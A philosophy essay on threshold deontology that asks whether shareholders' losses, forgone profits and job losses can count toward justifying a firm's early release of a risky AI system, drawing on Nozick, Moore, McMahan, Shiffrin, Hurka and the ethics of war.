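# Whether investor losses and forgone profits can justify endangering the public: what counts toward a deontological threshold

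## Constraints, thresholds and the question about money

Deontological theories hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than any alternative. Killing an innocent person is the usual example, and exposing people to serious danger is another. Many deontologists add that such a prohibition gives way when enough is at stake, and they nearly always illustrate this with lives, as when one person dies so that a thousand or a million may live. Companies tend to face a different choice, between selling a dangerous product now and delaying it to make it safer. The losses from delay are mostly financial: the firm's profits, its workers' wages and its shareholders' savings. It is far from obvious whether such losses help to justify endangering the public at all.

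### Constraints and thresholds

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), illustrate a problem with this view using a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If killing the healthy patient has no other relevant effects, a consequentialist has to tell the surgeon to do it. Almost everyone recoils from this, and deontologists think they are right to. They hold that killing the healthy patient violates a *constraint*, which is a moral prohibition on doing something to people that holds even when breaking it would produce somewhat better results.

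Suppose that killing one innocent person is the only way to save a larger group. A consequentialist kills once the group has two members. An absolutist refuses even if it has a million, in the spirit of the saying Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish". In *War and Massacre* (1972), Nagel explained the disagreement by saying that the absolutist gives priority to what one is doing to another person, while the consequentialist gives priority to which outcome would be worse. He thought that few people are completely immune to either way of thinking, which is why a real crisis can leave someone feeling that every option is unacceptable.

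*Threshold deontology*, also known as moderate deontology, is an attempt to keep both. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a threshold constraint as a prohibition that holds only up to a certain point, the *threshold*. In Alexander and Moore's example, an agent may not torture one innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, provided the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a master's thesis that defends the view, gives the extreme version, in which one may commit a murder to prevent a million comparable murders.

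The philosopher Saul Smilansky has argued that threshold deontology is really a kind of pluralism rather than a form of deontology, since either constraints or consequences can prevail, depending on the case. Cook replies that the view gives far more weight to constraints. Nagel once offered the example of requiring that fifty deaths be averted before one may deliberately kill an innocent person, and Cook reads this as a ratio of fifty to one. Alexander and Moore, however, think it may be possible to show that one version of the view, in which the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, reaches the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts. Even if they are right, threshold deontology still differs in practice from ordinary consequentialism, because it requires a very large surplus of good over harm before killing, while ordinary consequentialism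 requires only some surplus.

Someone who kills past the threshold can offer a *lesser-evil justification*. Unlike someone who pleads self-defence against an attacker, he concedes that the victim had done nothing to lose the right against harm, but he claims that the act was permissible because it averted something much worse. Criminal law has a similar defence. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute issued in 1962 as a pattern for state legislation, an accused person may argue that the evil he avoided was greater than the evil the law was meant to prevent. The commentary on a draft of the Code describes a mountaineer roped to a companion who has fallen over a precipice. He holds on as long as he can, then cuts the rope because otherwise both would die. The legal test requires the evil avoided to be greater, but not much greater. Robert Nozick (1968) pointed out in *Moral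 Complications and Moral Structures* that the Code has no rules for determining which evil is greater, and he presumed that juries would decide.

### Nozick and Moore

That 1968 paper also contains an early model of how a constraint can be outweighed. Nozick imagined two open-ended lists of features, those that make an act wrong and those that make it right. An act with only wrong-making features is impermissible. Most acts worth arguing about have features of both kinds, so a person's moral view must include a judgement about which set outweighs the other. Nozick wrote these judgements as inequalities. To address where to draw the line, he let some features contain a variable, as in "leads to the death of *n* persons". In this notation, a threshold is the number at which an inequality reverses. But Nozick left the list of right-making features open, and the model does not settle whether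 "spares shareholders a loss of *n* dollars" belongs on it.

His book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is much stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, Nozick treats rights as "side constraints": one person may not kill another even when that is the only way to stop a third party from killing three. His reason is that there are only separate people, and no social entity that could suffer a loss now for its own greater good later, so sacrificing one person harms him for the sake of others. Nozick allowed in a footnote that rights might yield in order to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He did not develop the exception, and the encyclopedia entry criticises him for never explaining why rights should win in every case short of it. The phrase suggests calamity, so a bad year for shareholders fits it poorly, though a financial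 collapse that ruined millions might qualify.

Money also enters Nozick's theory as compensation, a role easily confused with the one at issue here. He thought that one may sometimes cross another person's moral boundaries without consent, provided one pays that person due compensation. Where compensation is impossible or very difficult, as with killing, one needs the person's consent. The compensation goes to the person whose boundaries are crossed, whereas the money a firm cites when it points to its shareholders' losses would go to the shareholders.

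In 1987 an Israeli inquiry, the Landau Commission, largely defended the methods that the country's General Security Service used to interrogate terrorist suspects. Moore's *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) asked whether the Commission was right, legally and morally, and in it he called himself a "threshold deontologist". According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore meant that some acts are wrong even though they produce a net balance of good, but become permissible, and perhaps required, if that balance is great enough. On this view, that is "especially" so when the act averts horrible consequences rather than merely making people quite well off.

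The word "especially" would be out of place if only averted horrors could override a constraint. As Alexander words the view, making people very well off is a weaker kind of reason, but still a reason of the right kind. But this is one adverb in a critic's summary, so it would be rash to build much on it. In a passage that Cook quotes from a reprint of the article, Moore himself stresses that the threshold for torturing an innocent person is so high that almost no decision a real interrogator faces will reach it.

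### How high, and what counts

Moore borrowed the philosopher Joseph Raz's comparison of a constraint to a dam, which holds back rising water until it spills over the top. One can ask how high the threshold is and also which considerations count toward it.

Critics have mostly asked why a threshold should be set at one number rather than another, such as why the threshold for torturing one innocent person should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. As Moore describes it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Alexander's complaint is that thresholds are arbitrary additions made to rescue a theory from counterexamples. Alexander also raises the case where the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold. It seems that one could then endanger one more person, kill the innocent victim with a clear conscience, and save everybody else, including the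 person one had just endangered. Defenders have replied to such objections. Cook, for example, thinks that common-sense intuitions can locate thresholds without arbitrariness, and that the threshold for lying should be far lower than the threshold for murder.

The idea of a threshold leaves open which good effects count toward crossing it. The standard examples obscure this question because they weigh deaths caused against deaths averted. Even the definitions differ on it. Cook writes that one may violate a constraint only to *prevent* sufficiently bad consequences. Alexander and Moore speak of consequences so dire that consequentialism takes over. Alexander's restatement of Moore begins from a positive balance of consequences, which would seem to include benefits of every sort. A *relevant good* is a good effect that is allowed to count toward crossing the threshold. Everyone counts deaths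 averted as relevant goods, but they disagree about what else qualifies.

The height of the threshold and the list of relevant goods can vary independently. One philosopher might set an enormous threshold and count every benefit toward it, while another might set a modest one and count only deaths and grave injuries. The list also matters for Alexander's puzzle. If investors' losses are relevant goods, a firm just short of the threshold would not have to put more people in danger to reach it. It could sell more shares before making its decision, so that delay would hurt more investors.

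Alexander and Moore note that it is uncertain how one should reason once the threshold has been passed. Someone could hold that money does not count toward meeting the threshold but can matter afterwards, when there are several permissible ways of averting a disaster. They could then prefer the cheapest one without using money to justify the harm.

### The delay case

Suppose an AI firm has finished a system and can release it now or wait a year. Releasing it now carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths, although there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that nobody dies. A year of further work would remove the danger. Waiting would cost 100 million savers and shareholders $2,000 each, $200 billion in all, and some people would lose their jobs. Nothing else favors release. The system would not cure any patients during that year, and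 no rival firm is about to do something worse.

We assume here that releasing the system now would infringe a constraint against endangering people. Some deontologists would disagree, because they tie constraints to what an agent intends, and the firm does not intend anyone's death. On their view, good enough consequences can justify merely risking a death, without having to meet a threshold. Alexander and Moore report that deontologists have only fairly recently considered how constraints apply when a harm is merely possible. Anyone who thinks the firm infringes no constraint can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way, and the question of what counts toward a threshold does not arise.

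Comparing financial losses with deaths requires a common measure, and economists use the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL. Suppose that each of 100,000 people faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and would pay $140 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL for that group is $14 million, which is roughly the figure American regulators use. The VSL measures what people will give up for small reductions in their own risk. It does not measure what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death, or settle what a stranger may do to them for the sake of a third party's savings.

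Valued at $14 million each, the 1,000 expected deaths in the delay case come to $14 billion. The investors' loss is more than fourteen times as large. A consequentialist who accepted the conversion and thought nothing else mattered would release the system.

A threshold deontologist can treat the financial loss in three ways. The first is to exclude it. The $200 billion then contributes nothing toward the threshold, and unless the lost jobs count in some other way, the firm cannot justify the 1,000 expected deaths, however low the threshold is. The second is to count the loss in full, which makes it equivalent to about 14,300 deaths averted. The outcome then depends on the height of the threshold. A requirement of ten deaths averted for each one caused would permit release, while the fifty that Nagel mentioned would forbid it. The third is to count the money at a discount. At a tenth of its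 face value, the loss is $20 billion, which is more than the $14 billion value of the 1,000 expected deaths but well short of the "much worse" evil that a lesser-evil justification requires.

A larger loss would change some of these verdicts. If money counts at some fixed fraction of its value, however small, a large enough loss would cross any finite threshold, and a big enough firm could in principle face one. If financial losses are excluded, even a loss a thousand times the $200 billion would bring the firm no closer to a justification.

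## Lost capital, forgone profit and lost jobs as moral claims

The delay case uses a single figure of $200 billion, but a delay can cost people money in several ways. Equipment the firm has bought may become obsolete before anyone uses it, which destroys capital. The share price may fall. The firm may never make the profit it would have made that year. Some workers may lose their jobs, and other people may miss out on jobs the firm would have created. All five are called economic losses, but some are more plausibly harms than others, and the people who suffer them do not all have the same claim to protection.

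### Two accounts of harm

Philosophers often define harm by a comparison. McMahan's (2014) paper on the ethics of war, *Proportionality and Just Cause*, distinguishes two such accounts. An act harms someone on the temporal account if it leaves her worse off than she was before, and on the counterfactual account if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. The two accounts give different results in a case McMahan takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Bombers destroy a munitions store, and the explosion reduces the food supply of nearby civilians but also scares off criminals who would have killed them all. The bombing harms the civilians on the temporal account, because they have less food than before, but not on the counterfactual account, because they would be dead without it.

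| Loss | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital destroyed | Yes | Yes |
| Fall in share value | Depends on the starting date | Yes |
| Profit never earned | No | Yes |
| Job lost | Yes | Yes, unless the job would have ended anyway |
| Job never created | No | Yes, though often nobody can tell who would have had it |

Falls in share price are harder to assess. Suppose a saver bought a share at $50, watched it reach $120, and sees it drop to $100 when the firm announces the delay. She has lost $20 since the peak, but her share is still worth twice what she paid. Share prices also reflect the profits that buyers expect. If everyone had foreseen the delay, the price might never have reached $120 and then fallen, even though the firm's profits would have been the same. The fall and the forgone profit are therefore largely the same loss. A firm that added $200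 billion of lost profit to a $200 billion fall in its market value, and claimed that waiting would cost $400 billion, would be counting most of the loss twice.

The temporal account gives a reason to disregard forgone profit, because people who never receive a profit are no worse off than they were, but it has trouble explaining how death harms people. McMahan points out that making someone worse off implies a comparison between two states of that person, and a dead person has no later state to compare. Anyone who relies on the account to ignore the investors' forgone profit therefore also has a reason to deny that the people killed in a disaster are harmed.

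The counterfactual account avoids this problem, and McMahan thinks judgements of proportionality presuppose it, because they compare what will happen if someone acts with what will happen if nobody does. But on this account, harm is nearly everywhere. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, it is commonly believed that people are entitled to seek damages if and only if they have suffered some harm. If both this belief and the counterfactual account were correct, a shopkeeper would be entitled to seek damages from every customer who went elsewhere.

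The counterfactual account also removes the distinction between protecting investors from a harm and giving them a benefit, which investors' critics need. Releasing would leave each investor $2,000 better off than waiting would, and on this account the same $2,000 is both a harm of waiting and a benefit of releasing. So it makes no difference whether the firm says it is preventing the harm or providing the benefit.

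### Pure benefits

Shiffrin thinks the difference matters a great deal. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she asks whether parents can wrong a child by bringing it into existence, and she rejects both comparative accounts. She thinks harms are conditions, such as pain, injury, disability and death, that are badly at odds with what a person could reasonably want for herself. A *pure benefit* is a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm, such as extra money for someone who already has plenty.

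Shiffrin's best-known example concerns a rich man who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot visit them or ask their permission, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He takes care to avoid hitting anyone, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. The injured man keeps the gold, and he may even be glad, on balance, that it fell on him. Shiffrin holds that the rich man is still accountable for the injury.

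Shiffrin holds that a rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to save her from drowning. But a surgeon may not break an unconscious patient's arm to give her a better memory, or at least this is much harder to justify, even if she would value the memory more than she would mind the broken arm. In both cases the person comes out ahead and has not consented. Shiffrin argues that the cases differ because the rescuer averts a greater harm, while the surgeon provides a pure benefit.

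On this account, what a financial loss does to the person who bears it matters more than whether the loss is destroyed capital or forgone profit. An investor with ample savings who loses $2,000, in capital or profit, has probably suffered no harm in Shiffrin's sense, but a worker who loses her job and then cannot pay for food or medicine has. Most of the $200 billion would then be pure benefits that the investors go without, which would do little to justify endangering anyone.

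McMahan disagrees. He accepts that pure benefits may have less weight than the prevention of corresponding harms, but he thinks they do count, and can outweigh a bad effect that the same act has on the same person. One of his reasons comes from corrective justice, which concerns making good the losses people impose on each other. A court may order a careless driver to pay money to someone whose arm he has broken. The money neither prevents nor undoes the injury, yet nearly everyone thinks it can make up for it. That is true, but McMahan needs to show more, because the fact that a payment can make amends afterwards does not mean that the driver would have been permitted to break the arm deliberately and then pay.

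His other reason is stronger. He argues that saving someone's life enables her to go on enjoying pure benefits and does not prevent an intrinsic harm. Since one may plainly injure a person to save her life, pure benefits must be able to justify injuries. Shiffrin can reply that death is itself a harm on her account. But even if McMahan is right about death, the pure benefits in his argument are the whole remainder of a life. Showing that $2,000 can also justify an injury would take a further argument.

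McMahan's claim also doesn't fully fit the delay case, because the man with the broken arm receives the gold himself, whereas most of the people whom an early release would endanger own no shares in the firm. McMahan says that when an act harms and helps the same person, the harm it prevents need only be greater than the harm it causes. The firm needs a lesser-evil justification, which requires a much larger surplus of good over harm. If the threshold is ten deaths averted for each one caused, the firm needs $140 billion of relevant goods. The investors' $200 billion is enough at full weight, but it falls short if pure benefits count for less than 70 per cent of their face value. So McMahan's concession that they may count for less could rule out release, even on a fairly low threshold.

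### When a forgone good is a life

What people never receive can matter a great deal. In *War and poverty*, Oberman (2017) describes a state that faces a famine and then loses a worthless strip of land to an invader. If it fought with its outdated army, a thousand of its citizens would die, which is too many for the land. If it bought new weapons, it could win quickly with few casualties, but it would have no money left to import food, and a million people would starve. If a thousand deaths are excessive, a million certainly are. The million would die because the state failed to provide food, but Oberman thinks their deaths still count against the war.

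In a companion case, a wealthy state has also lost territory. It can feed its people and still fight, but it could instead spend the war budget on a new television for everyone in the world. Nobody thinks the missing televisions count against the war. Oberman argues that the first state has a duty to prevent famine, and its citizens are entitled to food, while nobody has a duty to give the world televisions. He concludes that forgone goods count as costs of an act when the agent had a duty to provide them and cannot fulfil it while performing the act. When those goods are lives, he gives them full weight, so a life lost because a state neglected poverty counts as much as a life that a war saves.

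Oberman cites estimates that the most cost-effective anti-poverty programmes save a life for $3,000 to $4,000. At the higher figure, $4 million would save 1,000 people, as many as the expected deaths in the delay case. If the firm had a binding duty to pay $4 million of this year's profits to such a programme, and waiting really made the payment impossible, then waiting would lead to 1,000 deaths, which would count toward release like any others. But the incompatibility condition would be hard to meet. A firm that can afford to forgo $200 billion can almost certainly find $4 million elsewhere, by selling some shares or borrowing, in which case the duty gives it no reason to release early.

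Oberman's test does not quite show that investors' forgone profit is irrelevant because the firm has no duty to make them richer. The test concerns which costs to count against an act that needs justifying. In the delay case that act is release, and the investors' profit is one of its benefits. Oberman does not claim that the benefits of a war count only if somebody was entitled to them. It seems that a state may not kill bystanders to give everyone else a television, but this is a separate judgement, and anyone inclined to count every benefit will want a reason for it. The test does, however, raise the question of what a firm owes its investors.

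### What investors can claim

Three arguments suggest that investors have at most a weak claim to protection from the cost of delay. The most familiar is based on consent. Shareholders receive whatever remains after the firm has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders. They buy shares hoping for a large return that nobody has promised them. One risk they accept is that making a product safe will take longer than the firm had hoped. People who freely accept a risk for a possible gain have no complaint of unfairness if they lose, so the delay does not wrong the investors.

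Investors may dispute that they accepted this particular risk. They could say they knew the product might fail but did not agree that managers might hold back a working product for other people's benefit. *Business ethics gone wrong*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a related complaint about running companies for the sake of "stakeholders", meaning everyone whose interests a firm affects. It argues that shareholders in such a company would bear the same risk of loss as in any other but have less to gain, which would discourage people from investing. The complaint has some force against managers who give the firm's money away, but less against managers who refuse to endanger the public, since anyone who buys shares in an aircraft or drug manufacturer expects the firm to hold back products that might kill people.

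Even if investors accepted the risk, that does not mean their losses count for nothing. A doctor deciding whom to treat first gives full weight to the life of an injured motorcyclist, even if he rode for pleasure and accepted the risk of a crash. Investors' consent shows that the firm would not treat them unfairly by waiting, but they could still be worse off. Someone who adds up all the good effects of release can therefore accept the whole argument from consent and still include the $200 billion. Consent does distinguish investors from the public, who never accepted the danger and would receive none of the returns.

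An investor can cheaply spread her savings across hundreds of companies, so that trouble at one of them costs her little. If she could easily have kept a loss small, she has a weaker claim that others should bear a danger to spare her from it. This argument from diversification works best against someone who put everything into one company hoping to get rich, and less well against people who have already diversified, as many of those losing $2,000 each may have. Spreading a loss over more people does not reduce the total, so diversification weakens the investors' case only if the size of each person's loss matters as well as the sum.

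Purely selfish investors with widely diversified holdings would favor release, even though they might die in the disaster. If the 10 million deaths were spread evenly over 8 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would raise each person's risk of death by 1 in 8 million. At a VSL of $14 million, avoiding that risk is worth $1.75 to each person, far less than the $2,000 each investor would gain. Everyone else would bear the same risk without any gain.

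The remaining argument tries to exclude the profit altogether:

1. Nobody has a claim to a profit that can be made only by wronging other people.
2. Releasing the system now would wrong the public.
3. The extra profit from this year can be made only by releasing the system now.
4. So the investors have no claim to that profit, and it cannot help to justify the release.

The opening premise is very plausible. A burglar's partner cannot complain that a new lock has cost him his share of the takings. But the claim that release would wrong the public assumes what is in dispute. Release is permissible if enough is at stake, and that depends partly on whether the investors' profit counts. Someone who thinks $200 billion is enough will deny that release is wrong, and so will deny that the profit would come from a wrong. The argument can persuade only those who already think the profit doesn't count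 or is too small to matter. The burglar's case seems clear because everyone knows burglary is wrong before asking what the partner stands to lose.

A natural repair is to replace "wronging" with "infringing a constraint". The delay case already assumes that release would infringe a constraint, so the premise no longer begs the question. But the revised premise excludes too much. It implies that a million people who could be saved only by killing an innocent person would have no claim to be saved, and that their lives could not help to justify the killing, as absolutists believe. To count the million lives but not the $200 billion, threshold deontologists must explain why lives can help to justify harm when money cannot, and a premise about constraints in general does not distinguish the two.

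The conclusion also conflates having a claim to a benefit with the benefit counting morally. Strangers may have no claim on a donor's money, yet the good it would do them is a reason for her to give it. Similarly, investors might have no right to this year's profit, but their gain would still be a good effect of release. So the argument could show that investors may not *demand* release without showing that their profit is irrelevant.

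### What managers may do for investors

Managers who favour release may say that their own opinion of the risk does not matter, because they have a duty to the people whose money they manage. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster answered this in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991). He accepted that managers have a special duty to shareholders that they do not have to employees or neighbours. But he argued, citing the legal maxim *nemo dat quod non habet* (no one can give what he does not have), that shareholders cannot authorise a manager to do for them what it would be wrong for them to do themselves. If it is wrong for someone to poison a river, it is also wrong for her to hire an agent to do it, and wrong for the agent to do it for her. The special duty to shareholders therefore applies only within the limits that bind everybody.

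Applying this principle to the delay case, suppose one person owns the whole firm and runs it herself. If she may not endanger the public to save her $200 billion, a hired manager may not do it for her. The principle does not settle whether she may. If her loss is large enough to cross a threshold, she already has permission and can pass it on. But the principle does rule out counting the same interest twice, once as the investors' financial loss and again as the manager's duty to prevent that loss. It leaves open whether 100 million small investors differ from a single very large one. If their losses can be added together to justify release, the total justifies it and the managers' duty adds nothing.

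Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970) is the classic statement of the opposing emphasis. Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the firm's owners and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while following the basic rules of society, in both law and ethical custom. He held that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected to do either. His examples include spending more on pollution control than the law or the firm's own interests require.

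Applying this to the delay case depends on the phrase about ethical custom. If custom forbids endangering people for profit, the executive has to wait, and Friedman's position is close to Goodpaster's. The pollution example suggests the opposite. Pollution also harms people, yet Friedman thought the executive should do no more about it than the law and the firm's interests demand. If no law prohibits the release, he might have seen a year's delay as charity at the owners' expense. But even this reading concerns only what an executive owes the owners, and does not show that the owners themselves may endanger strangers. Oberman makes a similar distinction about governments, where an elected leader can have the authority to decide how to spend public money and still spend it unjustly. A board can likewise have the authority to release a product and still act wrongly in releasing it.

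The legal scholar Einer Elhauge argues in the *New York University Law Review* that the law does not force managers to choose profit every time. He defends limited discretion to sacrifice profits in the public interest, partly because courts cannot tell a donation that will eventually pay for itself from one that will not. He adds that managers face social and moral pressure that shareholders do not. Someone who owns a few shares through a fund may never hear from the people the company endangers. If he is right, shareholders' wishes are poor evidence of what they would consider acceptable if they had to make the decision in public. However, the discretion has legal limits, and a sacrifice of $200 billion might exceed them.

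In *Times of Insight*, Goodpaster (2022) came to think that the dispute between shareholders and stakeholders had been too thin, because both sides appealed to people's interests without asking whether those interests were worth satisfying. Any group, he notes, can have misguided interests. In the delay case, then, the fact that 100 million people want $2,000 does not settle how good it would be for them to get it. Goodpaster also describes his own Catholic tradition, in which the common good never permits trading away the dignity of individuals for the good of the community. A threshold deontologist can accept his point about interests without accepting this absolute prohibition.

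### Employees and pension savers

The arguments about investors do not fully apply to the firm's employees. A worker's wage does not usually rise much if the product succeeds, so she has accepted less risk in exchange for less reward. She usually cannot spread her risk across many jobs, as an investor can across many firms. Losing a job can take away most of a household's income, along with the skills and friendships tied to that workplace, and it can shorten lives. The loss harms her on either comparative account, and on Shiffrin's too if she falls into hardship.

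Some theorists regard a firm as a network of contracts between investors, workers, suppliers and others. *Business ethics and the theory of the firm* argues that this approach does not ignore groups other than shareholders, and applies it to the conflict between shareholders and employees when a company cuts jobs. These contracts help explain why a job lost usually makes a stronger claim than a job never created. A dismissed worker had an agreement with the firm and may have moved house or turned down other offers because of it. People the firm would have hired later had no agreement, and many will find work elsewhere without ever learning of the vacancy. Still, a software engineer with three other offers loses less from dismissal than a cleaner does, even though the engineer's salary makes up more of the firm's reported wage losses.

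Pension savers are legally investors but often resemble employees. Many never chose the shares, because an employer enrolled them in a scheme and a fund manager did the buying. It is therefore hard to argue that they accepted the risk of this firm's delay, though their money is usually better diversified than that of someone who picks her own shares. If a scheme promises a fixed income, the employer normally has to cover a shortfall, but if it pays out whatever the investments are worth, the saver bears the loss. A loss of $2,000 is 0.4 per cent of a $500,000 pension fund and 10 per cent of a $20,000 one, and a retired person has little chance of earning it back.

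These are probably the best financial reasons for release, but they are also losses that money can repair. McMahan notes that judging whether an act is necessary involves comparing the different means of averting a threat. If the threat is hardship among workers and pensioners, paying them is an obvious alternative to endangering the public. Suppose that 50,000 workers each need $100,000 to get through the year, and that 5 million of the 100 million investors are pensioners for whom $2,000 is a serious loss. Supporting the workers would cost $5 billion and repaying the pensioners $10 billion. Split among the other 95 million investors, the total comes to about $158 each, on top of the $2,000 they already stand to lose. If nobody will pay, the hardship remains and counts in favour of release. But it amounts to $15 billion, and the same scale values the expected deaths at $14 billion, so the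 difference is far smaller than a threshold requires.

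## Which good effects can justify harming people: the debate in the ethics of war

The fullest debate about which benefits can justify harming people concerns war. Just war theory, the main tradition in this field, requires a war to be *proportionate*, meaning that its harm must not be excessive compared with the relevant good. Even a state resisting an invasion must meet this requirement. But wars also have good effects unrelated to the reason for fighting, such as creating jobs in arms factories and speeding up research. It is not obvious whether a government may count these effects when judging whether the deaths would be excessive.

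### Hurka's recession

Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), imagines a country that has a just cause for war and is also in recession. Fighting would end the recession, at home and across the world, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka agrees that this would be a benefit, but he denies that it could make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. "Killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods," he writes, and he says the same about faster progress in nuclear power and the satisfaction of soldiers who are bored with training. He proposes a *restrictive view*, one on which only some kinds of good effect can count. For him, the only relevant goods are those that belong to the war's just causes, such as repelling an invasion or preventing a genocide.

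Hurka sets no such limit on harms. On his view, a war's $200 billion cost to the world economy makes it harder to justify, even though a gain of the same size would not make it easier to justify. In the delay case, the investors' $200 billion would therefore not help justify release, but any economic damage from a disaster would count against release. If the disaster would destroy $10 trillion of property and kill 10 million people, the 1 in 10,000 chance of it adds an expected loss of $1 billion to the 1,000 expected deaths.

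Hurka does count some economic effects. He borrows a distinction from McMahan and Robert McKim's 1993 article on the Gulf War. A *sufficient* just cause can justify going to war by itself, while a *contributing* cause only adds to the justification once a sufficient cause is present. Hurka thinks that a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women would have been wrong, but that once the Taliban were harbouring terrorists, ending the repression counted in the war's favour.

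Averting economic harm can be a contributing cause if the harm comes from unjust aggression. If an oil-producing country caused a recession by shutting off its own exports, as it has a legal right to do, preventing that recession would not count at all toward justifying a war. But if Iraq had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and shut down both countries' oil wells, Hurka thinks preventing the economic harm would have been a relevant good. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka suggests that the explanation may lie in how the benefit arises. A wartime boom comes from the means of fighting, because the state spends money on weapons, whereas the oil would flow again because the war had achieved its just cause of ending the occupation.

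The investors' loss resembles the one caused by the lawful halt to exports, since the firm has every right not to sell its system yet. Now suppose the loss did come from a wrong, because saboteurs corrupted the firm's safety tests and the firm needs the extra year to repeat them. The firm seems no more entitled to endanger the public than before. Hurka's later suggestion fits this judgement, since a war against Iraq would have ended the wrong that was causing the loss, whereas an early release would recover the money without stopping or undoing the sabotage.

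### A gain, or the cost of a precaution

Hurka's other qualification concerns how an army fights. Suppose it can attack a target with cheap, inaccurate weapons or with expensive, accurate ones that would kill fewer civilians. Hurka thinks the army must often accept the expense, but he also thinks no army has to spend billions of dollars to save a few enemy civilians. Money saved in achieving a just cause must therefore be a relevant good.

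This matters for the delay case because the $200 billion can be described either as what investors would gain if the firm endangered the public or as what they would pay for a precaution that protected the public. Hurka appears to exclude it as a gain but count it as a cost.

Counting it as a cost would not necessarily justify the firm in refusing to wait. Waiting costs $200 million for each expected death it prevents. An army that spent $3 billion to spare three civilians would pay five times as much for each. But $200 million is also more than fourteen times the usual value of a statistical life. Hurka does not say where between these figures the duty to pay ends.

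Another reason to distrust describing forgone profit as a cost is that anyone who profits by harming people can call the profit the cost of not harming them. If war would bring a country economic recovery, for example, the forgone recovery could be called a cost of peace. If renaming a gain in this way were enough to make it count, Hurka's judgement about the recession would not hold.

The difference between spending money and failing to earn it does not seem to affect whether a loss can justify endangering the public. Suppose two firms have the same dangerous system. One could make it safe at once by buying $200 billion of equipment, and the other could make it safe only by waiting a year and forgoing $200 billion of profit. Their investors would lose the same amount, and the public would face the same risk. It would be very odd if the firm that needed equipment could release its system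 unsafely and the firm that needed to wait could not.

A better explanation is that the army's just cause already justifies an attack that kills some civilians, and the savings affect only how much the army must do to reduce those deaths. Hurka counts savings as reductions in the cost of achieving a just cause. An aggressor has no just cause, so it could not cite savings to defend using inaccurate bombs, even if they saved it $5 billion.

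To use this reasoning, the firm would need an aim other than money that could justify some danger to the public. If its system would save thousands of patients during the year, their lives might justify some risk, and the firm could then ask how much it had to spend on reducing that risk further. The delay case has no such patients, so the profit would have to serve both as the aim that justifies the danger and as the saving that excuses the firm from reducing it. Calling the $200 billion a cost of precaution should not change the verdict.

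Ordinary commerce may seem to be a counterexample to this. A bakery slightly endangers pedestrians when it sends out a delivery van to sell bread, yet nobody thinks its drivers must travel at walking pace, and the cost of greater caution plainly counts. But few people think that careful driving infringes a constraint, whereas the delay case assumes that releasing the system does. Someone who sees no moral difference between the van and the system should challenge that assumption.

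### McMahan's change of mind

In articles published in 2004 and 2005, McMahan argued that only certain goals can justify war and that other good effects do not count toward proportionality. If they did count, goods that cannot justify war would help to justify it, which he thought made no sense. Hurka and Kamm named this the No Sense Argument. McMahan later gave it up, and in his 2014 article he explains two mistakes in it.

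A goal can help to justify war even if it is not serious enough to justify killing on its own, and one mistake was to assume otherwise. McMahan now asks us to imagine a government that censors the press, rigs elections, restricts religious practice and forces some people into jobs they did not choose. Perhaps none of these wrongs alone would make it permissible to kill the officials responsible, but together they might. If they did, ending the censorship would be part of a just cause even though it could not be one by itself.

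The other mistake was to treat proportionality as a single requirement. McMahan thinks that someone responsible for a wrongful threat can become *liable* to harm, so that harming him to avert the threat does not wrong him. The harm is proportionate in the *narrow* sense if it does not exceed what he is liable to suffer. Only averting wrongs he is responsible for can justify it, so nobody may kill an enemy soldier on this ground to end a recession he did not cause. Bystanders are not liable to any harm, so harming them requires a lesser-evil justification, and the harm is proportionate in the *wide* sense if the good it does is great enough. McMahan still accepts the No Sense Argument for narrow proportionality, though he says it then follows trivially from the definitions. He sees no reason to apply it to wide proportionality.

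The people whom an early release would endanger have threatened nobody, so only wide proportionality applies to the firm. McMahan's retraction therefore removes one argument for ignoring the investors' money. He also gives an example in which economic benefits count. If the American government had foreseen that entering the Second World War would harm many Americans economically, it would have had to count that harm against entering. But McMahan thinks very much greater economic benefits to other Americans from war production could have outweighed the harm and justified it, even if those harmed were never compensated. He adds that much larger economic gains for some British or French civilians could likewise outweigh economic hardship for other British civilians.

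This is a serious objection to excluding economic benefits altogether. But in each of these examples McMahan weighs economic gains against economic losses, never against deaths. He grants that some good effects seem not to weigh at all against the harms of war, "or at least against certain types of harm". One could accept everything he says about the American economy and still hold that economic gains can offset only economic losses. The investors' $200 billion would then offset the expected $1 billion of property damage many times over, but nothing would offset the 1,000 expected deaths.

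McMahan says that the weight of goods outside the just cause depends mainly on whether harms and benefits are distributed justly. This is also a problem for the firm, because its owners would receive the profit, while most of the people in danger own no shares.

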